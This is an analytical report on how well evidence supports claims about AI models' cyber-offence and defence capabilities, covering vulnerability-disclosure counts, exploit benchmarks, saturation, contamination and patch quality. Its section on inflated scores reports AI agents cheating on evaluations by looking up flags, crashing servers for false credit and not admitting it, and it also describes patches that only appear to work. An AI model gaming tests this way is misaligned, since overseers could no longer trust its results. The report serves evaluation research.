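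VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account, the ledger listed another 4,866 as reported but not fixed. That brings the ledger's total to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so the two records seem to cover the same findings. Most likely, the ledger still lists about 400 fixed flaws as not fixed.

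This affects VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled. Between early September and November the ledger gained only 15 fixes, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which Anthropic hadn't reported to anyone who could fix them. By the dashboard's count, about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a fix. That is still low, but Anthropic seems to have sent more than half of the reports after the September count, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the details become public.

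The roughly 1,650 findings marked as duplicates in the ledger are also doubtful evidence for VulnCheck's view that other people found flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. Garrity's September analysis is better evidence, since it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If others can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well, and every month between discovery and repair becomes more dangerous.

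VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need time to write fixes. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results.

So far, attackers appear to have used few of the flaws. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic and found evidence of real attacks on two. It treats this as a reason to doubt the warnings that accompanied Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and if this worked, we would also expect few attacks. To interpret the two cases, we would need to know how often attackers use similar flaws found by people.

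Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic says they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, but Mozilla's result is unusually informative because Mozilla makes the software and both found and fixed the flaws. It repaired 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, since Mozilla was searching a different version and may have searched harder.

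### XBOW's test

XBOW, an American company that sells automated penetration testing, ran something closer to a controlled comparison. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the test, which used vulnerable versions of open-source web applications whose flaws were already known. A model had up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to find a flaw. It succeeded only if it found a way to exploit the flaw that XBOW could validate, so a plausible but false report did not count.

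Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. How much this matters depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed 50 in 100, a 42% reduction would raise the share of flaws found from 50% to 71%. If it missed only 10, the share would rise from 90% to about 94%.

The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this task than its predecessor. It is weaker evidence about discovering unknown flaws, because people had already found the flaws in the test, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. XBOW also found that, for the same money, running a cheaper model for longer often gave better results than Mythos Preview.

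Ziegler also reports that removing access to the running website hurt performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. This conclusion suits XBOW, which sells tests of running websites, but there is good reason to expect it. Some flaws arise only from how people configure and combine components that are safe separately, and source code doesn't show these flaws.

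### Irregular's test

Working with OpenAI, Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber test, which uses current software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Testers give the model an objective whose completion they can verify, such as making an unauthorised change, and the model has to work out how to achieve it. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

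These 86 successes include fewer than 86 new flaws, because some challenges only require a model to exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic setting. Irregular says that GPT-6 Astra found "multiple" zero-days and describes three findings in general terms. One, in a widely used open-source database system, let the model run its own code on the server. Another let it run its own code in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain the damage. The third let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read.

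These findings have reached the stage of a demonstrated exploit in the chain of proof, which is further than most of the 37,966 candidates. But Irregular was still disclosing them and had not reported that any maintainer had confirmed or fixed them. Maintainers might give the text-message flaw a modest severity rating, since an attacker would first need an app with access to the messages.

Irregular also grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges and 17% of the "Hard" ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. The overall improvement is clear, but the labels are not much help in judging which systems are now at risk.

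OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims more broadly that, with the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Irregular's examples support the claim about unknown flaws, but they offer less support for the claim about protection, given the disabled sandbox and the lack of success against the hardest targets.

### False alarms

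A model that finds every flaw may still be of little use if it also flags safe code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's examples are representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's unfiltered output.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a function from the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave that function to six other models, three times each, and they detected the flaw in all 18 attempts. After a reader pointed out a false alarm, Fort repeated the test with the repaired function. In 12 of 18 attempts, the models reported a vulnerability that was no longer there.

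If a model behaved like this on all code, and one function in a thousand had a flaw, it would raise about 666 false alarms for every flaw it found. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on real programs, because a repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. Even so, a perfect detection rate isn't enough to make a tool useful.

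OSS Scanner provides some evidence about Anthropic's less filtered output. By early November it had sent curl 45 reports. VulnCheck's analysis covers 34 of these. The developers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and not yet decided on the other nine. So about a quarter of the 25 reports they had decided on were real vulnerabilities, compared with the 94.2% that Anthropic gives for reviewed findings.

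Several things could explain the gap besides poor filtering. The outside firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers will not fix it, so curl's developers may have applied a stricter test. The code is also among the most heavily checked in the world, and when fewer real flaws remain, a larger share of alarms will be false. Stenberg also notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses.

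### Would other tools have found the same flaws?

Software makers had automatic tools for finding flaws long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it, while a static analyser searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been in heavily tested software for many years, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that was 27 years old. Earlier testing had missed these flaws, but that doesn't show what a fuzzer would find today with the same budget, or how many flaws a fuzzer would catch that the model misses. XBOW and Irregular didn't measure this either, because they compared models only with other models.

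The comparison with smaller and older models has attracted more attention. Fort gave eight inexpensive models, most of which anyone can download, isolated pieces of code. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully worked out the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another partly did. Fort concludes that the system around a model, which chooses the code to examine and checks the results, matters more than the model.

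Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replies that most of the work of finding a flaw is choosing the right code to examine. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and allowed each model eight attempts per file. None fully identified either flaw. The models named the right function as the main problem in only one of 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file. They did much better when Semgrep showed them just the faulty function.

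This is a good objection to using Fort's experiment as evidence that small models can discover flaws unaided, and Fort himself says it doesn't show that. But Semgrep's test doesn't settle the question either, because it used a simple prompt, while Anthropic let Mythos Preview run programs, test its guesses and decide which files to examine first. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that AISLE built around small models to do more of this work. AISLE's earlier record supports its position better. Fort reports that since mid-2025 AISLE has found over 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, using a range of models and a good deal of human expertise.

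The curl developers had a similar experience. Stenberg says that earlier AI tools led to more bug fixes than Mythos Preview did. The comparison is partly unfair, because the earlier tools were used when the easy flaws were still there to find. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* adds that Stenberg reviewed a report and never used the model himself.

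*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, weighs most of this evidence. It concludes, rightly it seems, that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that it is much less clear how far it improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published far more serious vulnerabilities after the model's release. In May, the number was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have produced much of the same rise with the same funding.

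A fairer test would give each model, and a fuzzer, the same programs and the same budget. Reviewers would check every alarm without knowing which tool had raised it. The results would also depend on which programs were chosen. Anthropic chose the 1,000 or so open-source projects it scanned first. Schneier on Security points out that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source code. They might find it much harder to spot flaws in the private software in one of Fennick's hospital beds, or much easier if nobody has ever checked it.

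The budget would also have to include people. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, and the computing for one exploit at under $2,000. But Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company assigned 11 security experts to its month of testing and used 40 billion tokens.

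## What do benchmark scores cover?

Benchmarks allow much fairer comparisons than counts of newly found flaws, because every model gets the same tasks. But a score describes performance only on the tasks chosen for that benchmark, so two models can both score 80% when one answered exam questions about security and the other took control of browsers.

### Six designs

Most attack benchmarks follow one of six designs. The simplest uses written questions, like those in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which contains more than 10,000 tasks of several kinds. Cybench has 40 CTF puzzles, and CyberGym has 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. AutoPenBench covers penetration testing. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the sixth, in which a model must carry an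 attack through several stages in a simulated organisation.

| Design and example | What the model receives | What it must produce | What earns the score | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (CAIBench) | A written question | An answer | A match with the answer key | About 70% for leading models, 2025 |
| CTF set (Cybench) | Files or a server with a planted flaw | The hidden flag | The correct flag | Close to 100%, early 2026 |
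| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | A description of the flaw and the program's code | An input that triggers the flaw | A crash | 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
| Exploit building (ExploitBench) | The vulnerable code, a description and the official fix | A working exploit | Up to 16 steps, with an automatic check on each | 100% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Penetration testing (AutoPenBench) | Access to a network with a vulnerable machine | A break-in | A flag on that machine | In 2025, agents found machines but not their vulnerable services |
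| Scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | A goal in a simulated organisation | An attack in several stages | Reaching the goal | 59% of attempts for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are not evidence that a model can discover flaws, because the model only has to exploit flaws that people have already found and located. ExploitBench shows the model the patch that repaired the flaw, and ExploitGym also gives it an input that triggers the flaw.

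What counts as success matters just as much. ExploitBench groups its 16 steps into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, gaining control outside it, and running the attacker's own code. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and Mythos Preview 37, so the two would have scored fairly close together on a benchmark that stopped there. But Mythos Preview reached the last tier on 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on none.

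OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines these steps into one percentage. A flaw counts in full if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise, it counts for the share of the 16 steps that the model completed. The score is the average over all 41 flaws. A score of about 50% could therefore come from a model that completed eight steps on every flaw but never ran its own code, or from a far more dangerous model that fully exploited half the flaws and made no progress on the rest.

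On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the second to one who will probably get a single chance.

Irregular builds CyScenarioBench's scenarios from real incidents. Some include simulated employees who may fall for a trick, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions login details. This makes CyScenarioBench one of the few benchmarks that test attacks on people as well as on software. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking which stages of an attack they test.

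### How to calculate coverage

Stage coverage is the share of a framework's attack stages for which a set of tests has at least one task. Method coverage is the share of the methods the framework lists for a given stage for which the tests have at least one task. Neither figure depends on how well any model performs.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks. In 40 of them the model has to exploit a flaw, which belongs to the weaponisation stage of the kill chain. The other ten are split evenly between reconnaissance, delivery, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. A model that solves only the exploit tasks scores 40/50, or 80%. The benchmark's stage coverage is 6/7, or 86%, because it has tasks for every stage except the one Lockheed Martin calls exploitation. Both numbers are high even though the model failed every task in five of the six stages tested. If those six stages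 counted equally, its score would be 1/6, or 17%.

A second model that solves all ten other tasks and half the exploit tasks scores 30/50, or 60%. It ranks lower, but the criminals who attacked Fennick might well have preferred it, because they also had to deliver the invoice, keep their foothold and find the designs. Dropping the ten other tasks from the benchmark would raise the first model's score to 100% but reduce stage coverage to 1/7.

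Real sets of tests have the same skew, as the 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues found. OpenAI used four public benchmarks to judge how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. The benchmarks test finding flaws, exploiting them and reverse engineering programs, which belong mainly to the weaponisation stage. OpenAI relied partly on Irregular for evidence about other stages.

Separate scores for each skill show where a model is weak more clearly than a single average does. In Irregular's set of 22 short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored much lower on evading detection.

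### Variety and difficulty

A benchmark can cover a stage and still test only a narrow part of it. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in one program, so a perfect score is little evidence of skill at attacking web applications, which *CVE-Bench* (2025) tests. SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, has 262 reverse-engineering tasks, but they come from only 19 programs, with variations in such things as settings and software protection. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. If the versions of a program are very similar, that result is closer to success on 19 tasks than on 262.

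The mix of flaws can change a score even within one program. On ExploitBench, several publicly available models gained limited control through flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a low-level format for running programs in a browser, but none did so through flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. A different mix could therefore have raised or lowered these models' scores a good deal. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types, so its score would probably have changed less.

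A benchmark's difficulty is separate from its breadth. ExploitBench is very hard but narrow, while a set of exam questions can touch on every stage and still be easy. Tasks can also be hard for different reasons. *PACEbench* separates the difficulty of the flaw, the complexity of the environment and the strength of the defences, with scenarios that range from a single flaw to a chain of flaws and a defended target. A model that gets better at exploiting difficult flaws may be no better at finding the one weak machine among many.

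AISI sorts its short tasks into four levels of difficulty. It reports that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. This was a large improvement in separate skills, but not necessarily in combining them over a long attack, as the cyber ranges require. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 16 papers, similarly says that CTF puzzles may not fully represent a penetration tester's work.

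### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Cybench reached this point quickly. A leading model from early 2024 solved four of its 40 puzzles (10%). By November 2025 the best score was 82%, which left about seven puzzles to distinguish a better model. A few months later Anthropic reported a score near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and described the benchmark as saturated.

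Scores on CVE-Bench also rose. In March 2025, the best agents exploited 13% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark when given five attempts at each. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using both CVE-Bench and its internal set of capture-the-flag challenges because its models' scores were too high to be informative.

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in the middle of May 2026. Less than four months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, even at its lowest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting. The benchmark therefore can't be used to distinguish the model's weakest setting from its strongest.

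*GPT-6 Astra*, noze's overview of the published scores, gives 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meanwhile changed its scoring slightly, which raised results. If the 78.5% predates that change, the change may account for a small part of the increase to 100%.

A saturated benchmark is evidence of a minimum ability, but it can't show how far a model exceeds that minimum. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 22 new challenges called Sandbox Bench, nearly all involving zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one, a far larger difference than a saturated CTF set could have shown. *ExploitGym* isn't saturated either. In May, the best model tested produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws, or 17%, and noze reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra on a slightly smaller revised set.

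Scores can also level off well below 100%. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* describes knowledge tests as saturated at about 70%, although the same models scored only 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. Calling the tests saturated is fair if the remaining 30% of questions are wrong or ambiguous, but otherwise models can still improve.

### Time horizons

A percentage can't rise above 100, so AISI also measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

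A model with a 16-minute horizon might solve nearly all tasks that take an expert five minutes and fewer than half of those that take two hours. The 16 minutes refers to how long a task takes an expert, not how long the model works, and the model may still solve some longer tasks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering had appeared. The revision raises the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Leaving out any one model changes the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

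Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. On the 4.7-month trend, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

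AISI's test could not settle the question because only six tasks were that long. Even if a model solves all six, the Wilson interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 61% to 100%. A model would have to solve at least 16 such tasks without a failure to raise the lower end above 80%. AISI also had few human timings for the six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain. If a model solves even the longest tasks, the test has no task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so its horizon could be 12 hours or far more.

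AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable, but this is a fortieth of the largest budget on the ranges. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest tasks under the limit and solved it every time when the limit was removed. With no limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published figures therefore show what models can do with a small token budget, and they probably understate recent models most.

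The doubling time also applies only to the skills these tasks test, such as exploiting websites and reverse-engineering programs in self-contained set-ups. It does not show that attacks on companies are doubling in length or effectiveness every 4.7 months.

### Why scores can be too high

A model may already have seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a particular danger with known flaws because the fix and the discussion of it are usually public. OpenAI describes a case from ExploitBench in which GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. The model then remembered a different published flaw in V8 and used that one to run its own code. (Lee and Brumley say that all their flaws date from 2024 or later, but the one in OpenAI's example has a catalogue number from 2023.)

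The model took control of the program, and it could do the same to someone with an equally outdated browser. But the test was meant to measure whether it could build an exploit from a patch, and in this case it couldn't. *ExploitGym* would probably have rejected the result, because it uses a second AI agent to check that the exploit relies on the intended flaw.

OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running the model's own code, which may be a stricter measure than the best of five attempts. The new set is still the better evidence for comparing the two models,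 and it shows that GPT-6 Astra's advantage doesn't come only from memory.

Other researchers avoid contamination by writing tasks from scratch. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* introduced 15 original challenges for this reason, and SRE-Bench uses private programs. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses current systems instead. A public set of new tasks becomes contaminated once later models train on it.

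Models can also cheat during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. On Cybench, some agents looked up flags or walkthroughs on the internet. CAISI found three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. These cases made up 0.3% of the records, too few to change any conclusion.

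The problem was bigger in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where 4.8% of the records showed an agent getting credit for overloading the server until it crashed, without exploiting the flaw. Both percentages are lower bounds. The importance of these false successes depends on how often the agents succeeded overall. If they succeeded in 90% of runs, the correction would be minor, but if they succeeded in 13%, more than a third of the successes would be false.

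It's reasonable not to call it cheating when an agent looks up how a type of flaw works, since real attackers use the internet too. But a model that can solve a puzzle only by finding its solution online would fail against Fennick's network, because nobody has published a walkthrough of it.

AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of the task. The models it checked did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to examine what a model did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These rates don't show how much cheating inflated the scores, because some attempts may have failed or come from runs in which the model would have succeeded anyway.

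Better graders prevent some of this. In ExploitBench, the grader hides a random value in the program's memory, and the model gets credit only if its exploit retrieves that value in several rounds. Lee and Brumley chose such checks because they distrust AI judges. But automatic checks can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 browser flaws, could not accurately identify which flaw a model had triggered. This limited how high models could score, and OpenAI replaced the grader with an AI agent that examines the model's work.

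### Why scores can be too low

Models often have abilities that a particular test fails to bring out, most obviously because they refuse the task. *ExploitGym* ran its main experiments with the developers' safeguards switched off, so that a refusal would not count as an inability. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means that an ordinary user would get less help than the scores suggest. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra likewise come from a version with special access for defenders, not the default one.

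The software around the model can matter even more. On CVE-Bench, an agent designed for Cybench exploited 2.5% of the flaws within five attempts, while a team of agents under a coordinating agent exploited up to 13%. Testing only the first set-up would have underestimated what the models of the time could do by a factor of about five.

Besides their standard set-up, Lee and Brumley tried one in which the software occasionally reminded the model to submit its work or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control through 22 flaws instead of 13. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection to Google's service failed about three times as often. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It ran its own code through one flaw there, which it had never managed in the standard set-up, and the average cost of a run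 fell from $51 to $10. No single set-up suits every model, so even a test with identical conditions can favour some of them.

Researchers also have to decide what "the same budget" means. A time limit penalises models that run on slow or busy servers. Under *ExploitGym*'s two-hour limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns (rounds of thinking and acting) as others. Lee and Brumley instead allowed every model 300 turns, whatever the cost. A run cost $204 on average with Mythos Preview and about $30 with Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker could have made nearly seven attempts with Opus 4.7 for the price of one with Mythos Preview. More attempts might not have helped, since Opus 4.7 never got outside the sandbox in the standard set-up, but three attempts per flaw are too few to be sure.

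## How strong is the evidence on defence?

There is much less evidence on detecting attacks, investigating them, and writing and installing fixes than on finding flaws, though defenders have to do all of these. The third version of Guo and colleagues' survey lists 24 benchmarks under the steps of defence. Of these, 13 test finding flaws, five test writing fixes, four test attack detection, two test triage and forensics, and none test installing fixes.

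This is partly because defence is harder to measure. Researchers can count successful attacks, for instance by the files stolen, but it is harder to count the attacks that a defence stopped or deterred. If Fennick bought an AI detection tool and then had no incidents for a year, the tool might have worked, or criminals might have picked another company. Defenders can also tolerate fewer mistakes. An attacking agent can fail nine times and still succeed on the tenth, but Fennick would soon switch off a mail filter that blocked nine genuine invoices for every fake one.

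### Detection and the base rate

A detector has to pick out attacks from a much larger amount of ordinary activity. Suppose that one in 10,000 events on Fennick's network, such as logins and downloads, is part of an attack. The detector raises an alarm for 99% of attack events and 1% of harmless ones. In a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attack events but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

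If *b* is the share of events that belong to attacks (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that set it off, then the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Detector | Real alarms per million events | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Catches 100%, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
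| Catches 99%, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, 0.01% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Catches 99%, 1% false alarms, but half of all events are attacks | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Detecting every attack would hardly help Fennick, but cutting false alarms a hundredfold would make half the alarms real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the original detector would create about a year's work for one analyst per million events. The same detector would look excellent on a test set in which half the events were attacks.

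Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, can be high even when most alarms are false. Fennick's detector is 99% accurate, and one that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. This may help explain why the second version of the survey by Guo and colleagues reports both very high accuracy on detection benchmarks and high rates of false alarms in AI detectors. Duplicates and accidental clues in the benchmark data probably contribute too.

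There is little evidence about the outcomes of using AI for cyberdefence in practice. Guo and colleagues cite systems already in use that look for malware and intrusions, and research in which models trained on raw network traffic outperformed older models that relied on features chosen by experts. They also mention a company that uses a chatbot with a grandmother's voice to keep telephone fraudsters talking. The company can count the hours fraudsters spend talking to the chatbot, but it can't easily count how many people would otherwise have been defrauded.

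### Twenty contests between AI agents

Cyber ranges avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers know when each attack starts and what it achieves. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 experiments. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, imitating one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a specialised security model. The defender had standard monitoring software and a 30-minute head start, during which it could change passwords and tighten settings. Each experiment lasted about six hours. The attacker won if it gained administrative control of the network or spread to at least three machines.

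The attackers won all ten contests on a range that simulated a company's network, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time, but won none on a range that simulated a military network. Changing the hacking group or the defender did not change who won on either range.

The military results can't show how much AI defence helped, because every contest had an AI defender and there is no undefended contest to compare them with. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers offer a limited comparison. In those, adding an AI defender cut attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%. Without a defender, an attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company range completely and about 48 hours to do the same to a military one. If the new military range was similar, six hours may have been too short for a complete takeover even without a defender.

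Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the results, because the attackers on the military range had run out of options and kept repeating the same scans. They may be right, but that would also suggest that the network's layout did much to stop the attackers. With only two ranges, the experiments can't separate the effect of the layout from the effects of the other differences between them.

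In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the program that the defender used to monitor machines, and controlled the machines through it. This is a risk for anyone who installs such a defender, because a defensive tool with access to every machine is also useful to an intruder.

The researchers have a commercial interest in this work. Several are from Alias Robotics, which makes the agents and alias2-mini, and one is from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the ranges. They designed the experiments mainly to test whether investigators can still identify hacking groups by their methods. Measuring the value of a defender would have required a different design.

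### Triage and forensics

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, provides controlled evidence on triage and writing fixes. The SQLite fix that was so hard to grade came from its semifinal. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), at least one of whom was on the winning team, analyse the final in *SoK* using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, where their systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws without human help. The scored part used 24 real open-source projects containing 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones.

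To test triage, the organisers also sent out 13 alerts like those a static analyser produces. Eight described real flaws and five were false. One team's system judged ten correctly and another's judged nine, while calling every alert real would have got eight right. With so few alerts, a score of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 50% to 92% (95% Wilson interval), so the test can't show that either system was better than that simple rule.

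Three other teams mostly confirmed an alert only when they had an input that triggered the flaw. Two of them made no mistakes, while the winning team wrongly confirmed two false alerts. This approach makes sense in a competition that penalises errors, but a system that can only confirm alerts can't rule out the false ones, which make up 99% of the alerts in the Fennick example.

Benchmarks show much more progress in reproducing flaws. Guo and colleagues report that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws in CyberGym in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5% by August 2026. However, CyberGym includes a description of each flaw, whereas an analyst at Fennick may have only an odd late-night connection to work from. In another benchmark, CTIBench, models have to identify the weakness and the technique in an attack that somebody has already described.

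Evidence about working security teams would be more useful. The Frontier Model Forum told the US Congress that AI agents can analyse large volumes of alerts, prioritise threats and write detection rules. That is plausible, but its testimony includes no figures for how much time the agents save or how many more attacks a team catches with them.

### Writing a fix

Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge by a wide margin. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, its system found 43 of the known flaws and correctly fixed 31. This can produce three different success rates:

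- 84% of the patches it submitted, as Zhang and colleagues calculate, which implies 37 submissions
- 72% of the flaws it found, the figure that the team prefers
- 49% of the 63 flaws in the scored projects

A software maker that has to review every patch would care most about the 84%, and its customers would care most about the 49%. The measure behind the 72% can also mislead when it is used to compare teams. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winning team's patching system, notes that the team with a perfect rate had produced only one patch. The paper also counts 70 intended flaws instead of 63, probably because it includes five projects that the organisers left out of the scoring.

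The counts in Zhang and colleagues imply that the seven teams between them correctly fixed 43 of the 63 flaws, more than any one team did. Their systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten of the projects and patched 12 of them. *PatchIsland* reports that the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, which is about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws. This figure includes the cost of finding the flaws and of several teams fixing the same one, but not the two years of engineering beforehand.

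Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to crashes and other failures, so the final ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at security. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. But for a defender who needs protection every day, reliability is a large part of being good at security.

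### Fixes that only look right

A fix has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and automatic tests often can't show whether it has. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws. For 53 of them, it wrote a patch that stopped the crash and passed the available tests. Two experts then examined the patches and rejected 20. Automatic tests alone would have given a success rate of 84%, but after the experts' review it was 52%.

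Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Some systems in the final were more accurate, partly because they tested each patch with more inputs, but 16–21% of the patches from the two highest-scoring teams were still wrong.

*PatchBench* (2026) found the same problem in newer agents. It tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. Many of the agents stopped the original crash, but far fewer of their patches passed the full set of checks. The tests cost about $6,500 in total, or less than $3 per attempt.

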